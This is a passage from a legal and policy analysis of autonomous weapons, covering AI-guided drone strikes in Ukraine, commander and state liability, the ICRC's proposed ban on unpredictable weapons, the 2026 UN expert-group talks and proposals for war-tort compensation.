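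Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs were its own. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. But reporters photographed modules from two other drones, and the article contains no picture of the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

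The table compares the two events, taking the published accounts as true.

| | Near Bakhmut | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the area | The Ukrainian forces running the test | Russian operators, who chose one petrol station |
| Target type | Everything in the area | Objects that the software could recognise, such as propane tanks |
| What nobody could foresee | Who would be there, and whom each drone would hit | Where the drone would crash, and who would be below |
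| Recall after launch | Unclear | Apparently impossible |
| Known controls | A set area, a single trial, a check afterwards | A programmed route and a list of target types |

### Limits that work without a radio link

When an enemy jams the link, a drone can still operate within limits that its crew loaded before launch. How well each limit works depends on the equipment used to enforce it.

A drone needs only a clock to keep to a time limit, but to keep to an area limit it must know where it is, and jamming often disrupts satellite navigation as well as the control link. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, explained in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that the AI Molniyas have no satellite navigation. They navigate by comparing the camera's view with stored images, fly to a designated point and look for a target there.

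The area a drone may search must be reduced to allow for errors in its calculated position. If planners have checked a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres and the drone's calculated position may be wrong by up to 300 metres, that position must stay within 700 metres of the centre to ensure that the drone remains inside the circle. This leaves (700/1,000)², or 49%, of the area.

Limiting a drone to certain types of target depends on its ability to recognise them, which the enemy can disrupt. People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. The sheets may save a petrol station, but a drone that cannot find the propane tank may then select another target unless its programmers have set it to abort.

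A simple model shows how the three limits work together. Suppose civilians enter the area independently, at an average of *r* per square kilometre per hour. The area is *A* square kilometres, the drone searches it for *T* hours, and *q* is the chance that it would attack any given civilian it saw. If it would find everyone who entered, the probability that it attacks at least one civilian is:

P = 1 − e^(−rATq)

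With *r* at 0.1, some invented missions give:

| Mission | A | T | q | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack everything | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 18% |
| Attack everything, half the area | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| Attack everything, half the area and half the time | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 5% |
| Attack only military vehicles | 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1% |

According to Kokhanovskyy, *q* was 1 near Bakhmut, so all the protection had to come from the limits on area and time and from whatever the team knew about who was there.

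The model does not cover accidents like the one in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone crashed on the way to its target and killed people. A fuse that armed only within a few metres of a recognised target might have prevented the explosion. But it would also keep the warhead from exploding when a drone came down short of its target among enemy soldiers, which is presumably why an army might not want one.

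### When nobody can call the drone back

The legal duty to take precautions includes cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. An operator with a working video link can do this until the last seconds before impact. Without a link nobody can, so precautions depend on what the launching officer knew and arranged before take-off.

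Gunners cannot recall a shell after firing it, but it lands within a minute or two at a point that somebody chose. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) gives the Molniya drone a declared range of up to 40 kilometres. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, flying that far would take 24 minutes, which is long enough for civilians to gather in the area, for example in a queue at a petrol station.

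Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilians arrive during the flight, and that an operator watching over the video link would notice them and abort four times out of five. The risk of hitting them is then 2% with the link and 10% without it. An officer who thinks the target justifies a 5% risk may launch the drone only if it has the link.

The drone the Russians used in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so Ukrainian jammers had nothing to disrupt and detectors had no signal to find. Someone had decided well before the launch to give up the ability to recall it, so the Russians could not claim that jamming had made them lose control.

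They may also have had alternatives. Beskrestnov says Russia is already testing a Molniya connected to its operator by a glass fibre, which emits no radio signal and is immune to jamming. A receive-only radio could also have accepted a recall code, when one got through, without revealing the drone's position. The duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon, so sending a drone that nobody can stop seems unlikely to satisfy it if a fibre could reach the target.

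### Why a drone is not a subordinate

To convict a military commander of his subordinates' crimes under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor must prove four things:

1. Forces under his effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
2. He knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or were about to.
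3. He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or stop it, or to report it for investigation.
4. The crime resulted from his failure to control them properly.

A drone cannot take the place of the forces in this list, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind and software doesn't have one. If the program picks the wrong target, there is no crime by a subordinate for the commander to prevent or punish. Judges could hardly solve this by treating the drone as a soldier, because the Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

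The doctrine still applies to the crews who launch the drones and to their commanders. If a crew launches drones at petrol stations that it knows serve only civilians, its commander may be liable for failing to stop the crew. An officer who ordered the attack is liable for the order, whether or not he could control the drone afterwards. Preliminary Ukrainian assessments name Russia's 50th Varyag brigade as the main operator of the AI Molniya. If that is right, the brigade's commander would find it much harder to plead ignorance once civilian deaths had been reported.

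Prosecutors have already pursued commanders over strikes with weapons that steer themselves after launch. In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for two senior Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the two men were responsible, citing both orders and failure to control their forces. The accusations, which remain unproven, concern the commanders' conduct of the campaign rather than the behaviour of any one missile.

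### Reckless launches and indiscriminate ones

An officer who launches an unpredictable weapon may hurt civilians without wanting to or knowing that she will. If she knows there is a serious risk and takes it without good reason, she is reckless. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds that unpredictable weapons reopen the dispute. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in 2003, when it convicted a general for attacks on civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires a person to mean to cause a result or to know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, and the court's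 judges have interpreted the knowledge requirement as near certainty.

Under the stricter test, a general who orders many launches can have the required knowledge even when a lieutenant who launches one drone does not. Suppose each launch into a city has a 5% chance of killing a civilian. The lieutenant is far from certain to kill anyone, but if the general orders 100 launches, the probability that at least one kills a civilian is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. He then has the required knowledge, provided the court treats the launches as a single attack. Even so, that knowledge could not be enough for a conviction, since a general planning a lawful artillery campaign also knows that some civilians will die. The prosecutor would still have to show that civilians were the target or that the expected harm was clearly excessive.

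An attack can also be unlawful because it is indiscriminate. An attack is indiscriminate if the attackers do not aim at a specific military objective, use a weapon they cannot direct at one, or use a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. But Bo and colleagues point out that there is no international definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and that failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime. An officer can therefore break the laws of war without committing a crime that a court could try, although her state may be responsible for the violation.

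Near Bakhmut, an order to destroy everything was lawful only if the team had good reason to believe that the area contained nothing but enemy troops and equipment, with nobody surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The public does not know what the team checked before launch, so outsiders cannot judge whether the test was reckless. The drones were very predictable in one sense, because Kokhanovskyy knew they would attack whatever they found, but he could not know who that would be.

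Legal responsibility for the Zaporizhzhia attack depends first on whether the petrol station was a civilian object and whether the operators knew it. If both are true, they intended an unlawful attack, and the drone's unpredictability is no defence. Petrol stations seem to have been deliberate targets that summer. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that another type of AI-guided Russian drone, the V2U, attacked stations in Kharkiv in May.

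A station that fuels army vehicles might be a lawful target. The officers would then have had to weigh the military gain against the harm they expected from exploding propane and from a new kind of drone flying low over apartments. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May. If earlier ones had also hit buildings, sending another over the same streets would be good evidence of recklessness, but the records that could show this are in Russia.

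### What wreckage, logs and mission files can prove

After a drone attack, Ukrainian investigators have the wreckage, but the people who planned the attack are on the other side of the front. Investigators can still open a case without first proving how a drone chose its target. Ukrinform's *Drone attack on Zaporizhzhia kills two, wounds seven* (2026) reports that regional prosecutors began a war-crime investigation after drones killed two women in Zaporizhzhia on 22 June.

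| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna | Nobody was steering by radio. | Whether software chose the target or the drone flew to fixed coordinates |
| Computer module | The drone could have run recognition software. | Whether it did |
| Mission file with terrain images | The planned route and destination | Who approved them, and what that person knew |
| List of target types | What programmers trained the software to attack | What it identified on this flight |
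| Decision log with camera images | What the software identified, when, and with what confidence | Whether its users had been warned of such errors |
| Launch orders and test reports | What people knew and decided | How the drone behaved in flight |

The case for autonomy in Zaporizhzhia is fairly strong because the missing antennas, the radio silence, the module and the code all suggest it, though each is weak evidence alone. When Ukraine's military intelligence found the same Nvidia module in a Russian cruise missile, it said only that this "may indicate" AI, according to *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*. A drone flown by a human through a fibre-optic cable would also have no control antenna. The case also depends on the drone that killed the three people having had the same software as the others, which is likely for drones in one attack but still an inference.

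Reports differ slightly on what that software can recognise. In one, the drone was looking for objects such as propane tanks. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* says the modules appeared to have learned to recognise petrol stations as well. The difference affects whether a person chose the station as a target, because a drone that recognises stations could, in principle, attack one that nobody had picked, whereas a drone that recognises only propane tanks would need a person to send it to a station.

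Investigators could run the recovered program on new footage of the same streets to learn what it tends to classify as a tank, and from which angles. But without the images from the flight, they could not establish what it identified on 6 July. They may also have few intact drones to examine. Beskrestnov says the AI Molniya that Ukraine shot down in July had a separate circuit meant to blow it up when someone opened the top cover.

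Bo and colleagues think that opaque software will make investigations harder but that digital logs could make them easier. A drone like the Molniya cannot transmit its log, however, and the warhead will probably destroy it. As a precaution, the launching unit could easily keep a copy of the mission file and the exact software version, with the name of the officer who approved them. This record would survive the explosion and help an army investigate itself, but it would not help the victims' side unless the army handed it over.

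### Is individual intent the right test?

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that rules built on individual intent fail to cover cases like the Zaporizhzhia strike, one of its main examples. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Once an enemy has jammed a drone, only what people did before launch can count towards their liability, and it may be impossible to verify what the drone detected. If a weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact, its commander is therefore unlikely to face trial. He wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

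In 2013 the military lawyer Michael Schmitt gave the usual reply that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible, as Wood also held. Losing the link means people have to be careful earlier, and they can be judged on that care.

The reply seems stronger for Zaporizhzhia. The operators reportedly chose a particular petrol station, although they did not choose the three people who died. An artillery officer who shells a petrol station does not choose his victims either. Criminal law requires him to intend an attack on civilians or civilian objects, but it has never required him to choose the victims.

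Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument is stronger when an officer sends a weapon to search a wide area, knowing that it might well kill civilians but not certain that it will. She may be reckless, but the ICC would probably acquit her. The same gap exists for artillery, but it will matter more if armies often launch weapons with a known risk and no chosen victim. States could close the gap without giving up individual fault by making it a crime to launch such a weapon recklessly. If the officer took every feasible precaution and nobody could have foreseen the death, an acquittal would be fair, and the victim's family would have to seek redress from the officer's state.

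Rules that make companies liable would need to specify carefully which companies they cover. Nvidia says that the Jetson Orin is a consumer product, that the company does not sell it in Russia, and that it cannot track second-hand sales. Whoever wrote the code that makes a drone search for propane tanks knew much more than Nvidia about how their work would be used.

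## International proposals to prohibit unpredictable weapons

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit the use of the least predictable weapons. Such a ban would apply before a weapon has killed anyone, whereas criminal courts can act only afterwards. United Nations negotiators came close to agreeing on a text on the subject in 2026, but they removed most of the wording about predictability in the last days of the talks.

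### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* sets out its recommendations of 12 May 2021 to all states, which include a binding ban on autonomous weapons whose design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. The ICRC gives indiscriminate effects as a main reason, since a commander who cannot tell what a weapon will do cannot direct it or limit its effects as the law requires. Because the ban would cover use as well as design, it could forbid using a munition over a town but allow using the same munition over the open sea.

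The ICRC's proposal would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to confine these weapons to targets that are military "by nature". A tank meets this test, but a petrol station becomes a military target only through its use, such as fuelling army trucks, which a drone's camera is unlikely to establish. The rule would therefore put all petrol stations off limits to autonomous weapons, including the few that soldiers could lawfully attack. It would do less to protect the farmer with the plated tractor, because the software misidentifies his tractor as a tank.

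### What "sufficiently" could mean

Taken literally, a ban on unpredictable weapons would cover every autonomous weapon. As an ICRC position paper (2026) notes, no user can determine in advance exactly what such a weapon will hit or when. The ICRC's recommendation therefore relies on the word "sufficiently" to separate the weapons that states should ban from those they should only restrict, but it sets no numerical threshold.

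The weapons convention already sets numerical limits for a similar requirement in its rules on mines, amended in 1996. Of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. But a mine's timer works much the same anywhere, whereas an autonomous munition's errors depend on which vehicles it encounters, so a limit for such munitions would have to be specific to a place and task. The ICRC (2019) has also pointed to civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars, which set strict requirements for predictability, operating limits and human intervention or a fail-safe.

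An official could test separately whether the loitering munition's effects can be understood, predicted and explained, as the ICRC proposes to require. To test understanding, she shows a trained crew 100 photographs of vehicles, asks which vehicles the munition would attack, and checks their answers by running the software on the same photographs. To test explanation, she gives engineers the log of an attack and asks what caused it. If they say the steel plate did, she removes the plate from the image and runs the software again. If the software still selects the vehicle as a target, their explanation was wrong.

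Testing whether a crew can predict what a munition will attack requires field trials. Before each of 200 trials, the crew lists the objects the munition might attack, and an official counts every attack on anything else as a surprise. If the ministry tolerates a surprise rate of 3%, the munition passes with one surprise, because the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2.4%. It fails with two, which raise the bound to about 3.1%.

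A crew could cheat this test with vague forecasts such as "It will attack some vehicle in the search area", which is nearly always right. The official therefore also needs to require that the commander could lawfully accept every outcome in the forecast. The vague forecast is good enough in a desert where all the vehicles belong to the enemy, but not in a farming district, where "some vehicle" includes tractors. On this reading, a weapon is sufficiently predictable for a particular place if surprises are rare there and the crew can narrow its forecast to lawful outcomes.

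Choosing 3% would still be a political decision, and the test result would no longer hold once the enemy changed tactics. But two officials assessing the same weapon would reach much the same answer with such a test, which they would not with the word "sufficiently" alone.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings on its text between 2024 and 2026. The UN's disarmament office lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). Delegates adopted it by consensus at a session that opened on Friday 4 September and ended in the early hours of Saturday. The report contains elements for a possible instrument but leaves open whether that instrument would be a treaty.

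The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements the following week at a preparatory meeting. An unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records what he said. Besides defining the weapons, the elements ask states to:

- apply international humanitarian law to them, including its prohibitions and restrictions;
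- keep enough control and human judgment to comply with the law of armed conflict, using measures that the text specifies;
- reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life;
- make it possible to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances;
- take measures on responsibility and accountability.

The near-final text also provided for legal reviews of weapons. Its passage on human control probably covered limits on targets, time and area, because the chair said on 3 September that part of the passage followed the group's 2023 report. That report had asked states, when necessary, to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and to train operators.

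The chair explained the definition in a UN-transcribed session a few hours before the adoption. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. It makes nearly the same distinction as the American directive between a crew that picks out a particular enemy formation and one that only names a category, such as tanks.

Some of the arguments concerned single words. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacture and other matters from an early draft because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He described this change on 3 September, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Delegates also changed a phrase to "control and human judgment", which might suggest that a machine could do the controlling.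 Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript.

The chair told delegates that some of them did not regard certain terms in one paragraph as agreed terms of humanitarian law. He had changed that paragraph to require that the effects "can be understood", because it was difficult to ensure that anyone did understand them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that references to ethics and to design and development were also removed. It attributes the weakening of the text to states including Russia and the United States.

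Of the ICRC's three verbs, only "understand" seems to remain, and in a weak form. An engineer at the factory might be able to understand a weapon's effects while the officer who launches it does not. A requirement to understand *anticipated* effects also does little about unanticipated effects, which are the most likely to leave nobody to blame.

The elements are not binding. Türkiye stated for the record that it reads "must" in the text as restating duties that each state already has. It also read one paragraph as allowing a weapon to navigate and protect itself autonomously within mission parameters that a human has approved.

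### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A majority of the parties already supported negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. The UN General Assembly had already asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

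The convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The expert group will develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that the group is due to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, which could still be a binding protocol.

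Russia had given its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. It holds that existing humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons, sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, and thinks the weapons can reduce the harm war does. It accepts that humans must stay in control but wants each state to decide how. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding rules, and sought flexibility on human judgment even in the non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

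In September, Austria argued for the other side that separate national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. The ICRC said after the conference that states had missed an opportunity, and repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", Anews reports. She conceded that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

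The consensus rule may matter more than the change of verb. A group that "develops" an instrument can still draft a full treaty, but any single government will be able to block its adoption in 2028. Campaigners have named the General Assembly as an alternative forum. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through talks outside the convention, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. If states banned unpredictable weapons in the same way, the countries developing the most capable ones would probably not join.

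### Whether predictability is the right test

Earlier bans under the convention mostly concern things that an inspector can check. One forbids weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, which is easy to test. Predictability is harder to check because it is a matter of degree and depends on the crew and the place as well as the weapon, so two armies could buy the same munition and disagree in good faith about whether the treaty allowed it.

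The usual reply is that the law of war already relies on matters of degree, such as the rules that civilian harm must not be "excessive" and that precautions must be "feasible". This is true, but those rules guide a commander's decision about one attack, while a ban has to settle whether a ministry may buy 10,000 drones. The reply therefore works better for a rule about use than for a rule about possession. A treaty could ban only the weapons that would fail the test wherever they were used, such as one that changes its own target list during a mission, and limit how others are used.

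A predictable weapon can also be used to commit a crime. A drone that reliably finds and blows up petrol stations would pass any test of predictability. So would one that kills everyone in an area, as the drones near Bakhmut reportedly did. The ICRC does not treat predictability as the only requirement, though. Its separate proposed ban on targeting people would cover the drones near Bakhmut, and humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilian petrol stations. Predictability is still necessary because a commander needs to know what a weapon will do before he can judge whether using it is lawful.

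Commanders can do more to prevent errors they can predict, which is a reason for the law to address predictability as well as limit harm. Suppose two drones each hit a civilian vehicle in 5 missions out of 100. One makes all its errors in heavy dust, which affects 10 of the missions, and the other's errors follow no pattern that anyone can find. A commander can avoid all five of the first drone's errors by cancelling the ten dusty missions. Cancelling ten of the second drone's missions avoids half an error on average, and only cancelling all hundred is certain to avoid all five.

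The most serious worry is that a ban would exclude adaptive weapons that save lives. Suppose that soldiers make 10 wrongful attacks in every 1,000 and an opaque, adaptive munition makes 2. Under a ban based on predictability, a military would have to send the soldiers, and more civilians would die. The ICRC's wording partly addresses this worry because it concerns a weapon's effects. A drone that picks its own route within an area planners have checked moves unpredictably, but its effects may be quite predictable. The ban would mainly affect weapons that adapt how they choose targets.

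Adaptation there might sometimes be useful too, if a weapon learned to recognise a new decoy. Supporters of the ban can reply that the figure of 2 in 1,000 describes past conditions, and that without knowing why the munition makes its two errors, nobody can predict when the rate will jump to 20. That is a good reason for caution with a new weapon, but a weaker one as evidence accumulates. After 100,000 attacks in many kinds of terrain against several enemies, a low error rate would be better evidence than an engineer's explanation. A treaty could let armies build up such a record by using a poorly understood weapon in places without civilians.

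### When the state is responsible

States are already responsible for their armed forces under general international law. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Bérénice Boutin applies these rules to military AI in *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She considers both wrongful use of a system and failures that occur before it is used.

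The use of an autonomous weapon by soldiers is usually easy to attribute to their state. Soldiers are organs of the state, so what they do with a weapon is the state's conduct, whether or not the weapon selects its own targets. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for the acts of its soldiers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and considered it irrelevant whether they had exceeded their orders. A government would be unlikely to avoid responsibility by arguing that a drone had exceeded its orders.

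It is harder to determine whether the conduct breached an obligation. International law has no general requirement that someone be at fault, but particular rules may require it. The duty of proportionality depends on what the attacker expected. Many lawyers also think that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not breach the duty of distinction. If they are right, and nobody could have foreseen that the munition would attack a plated tractor, the state may not have breached any obligation in the attack that killed the farmer. The responsibility gap would then extend to the state.

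The duties that apply before an attack narrow this gap. States must review new weapons, take feasible precautions and ensure that their forces respect the law. Boutin argues that a state can be responsible if it develops or buys an AI system without ensuring that the system complies with international law. Courts have long held states responsible for what they failed to do. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

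A state can fail in such a duty even if no individual does. Suppose a report about plated tractors must pass through five offices to reach the engineers, and each office passes on 95% of the reports it receives. The chance that the report arrives is 0.95⁵, or 77%. A clerk who mislays one report in twenty has not committed a crime and may not even deserve a reprimand, but the state has set up a system that loses nearly a quarter of its safety warnings, even though it could have sent them directly. The investigator of the Kabul strike described a failure of this general kind, spread across many people.

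These duties require a state only to make a reasonable effort, so the ministry has met them if it did everything it reasonably could, even though the farmer died. His family would have trouble bringing a claim in any case. Only governments can bring claims between states, and the farmer's government may have other priorities. The International Court of Justice also held in 2012 that a state is generally immune from civil claims in another country's courts over what its forces did in an armed conflict.

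### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a different kind of liability in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the wrongdoer owes money but does not go to prison. Crootof pointed out that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so no one could be convicted of a war crime. She would make the state pay for such serious violations without requiring victims to prove fault. A 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, extended her proposal to all weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks. The farmer's family would clearly have a claim under the later version, but under the earlier one they would first have to show that the strike was a serious violation of humanitarian law.

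States have accepted liability without fault for at least one other dangerous activity. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, however careful the launch was. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

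Without such a rule, payment depends on diplomacy. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

Liability without fault would change how often a ministry uses a weapon, as well as how carefully. The economist Steven Shavell made this point about ordinary accidents in 1980. Suppose the munition, despite every reasonable precaution, kills a civilian by mistake once in 50 attacks, and each death costs £1 million in compensation. If the ministry pays only when it has been careless, it pays nothing and has no financial reason to attack less often. If it always pays, each attack costs it an average of £20,000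 in compensation. The ministry will still attack an important headquarters, but it may decide that a lone parked truck is not worth £20,000. It would also have a reason to pay for better training data.

Requiring compensation for civilian harm would only partly encourage useful unpredicted behaviour. If defence ministries had to pay for all civilian harm, as Crootof proposed in 2022, a drone that found a route away from a village would save its ministry money. If the rule covered only autonomous weapons, the ministry could avoid paying by sending soldiers instead. Neither version would reward a ministry for stopping the enemy from killing civilians, so it might be as reluctant to deploy a good air-defence gun as an officer who considers only the blame he could face.

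Compensation also affects ministries more than officers. A lieutenant will not notice a payment from the national treasury unless the army takes it out of her unit's budget. A rich country might treat the payments as the price of using an unreliable weapon. If courts based compensation on lost earnings, killing a poor farmer would cost less than killing an engineer, so a fixed sum for each death would be better.

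The worst side effect might be secrecy. Victims would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove whose weapon killed their relatives and, under the narrower rule, that the weapon was autonomous. A state that owes £1 million for every strike it can be linked to has a reason to keep no logs and to build drones that destroy their own memory. States could make keeping logs cheaper than losing them by agreeing that any party that used autonomous weapons in an area must pay for an unexplained strike there unless it produces records showing that it is not liable.
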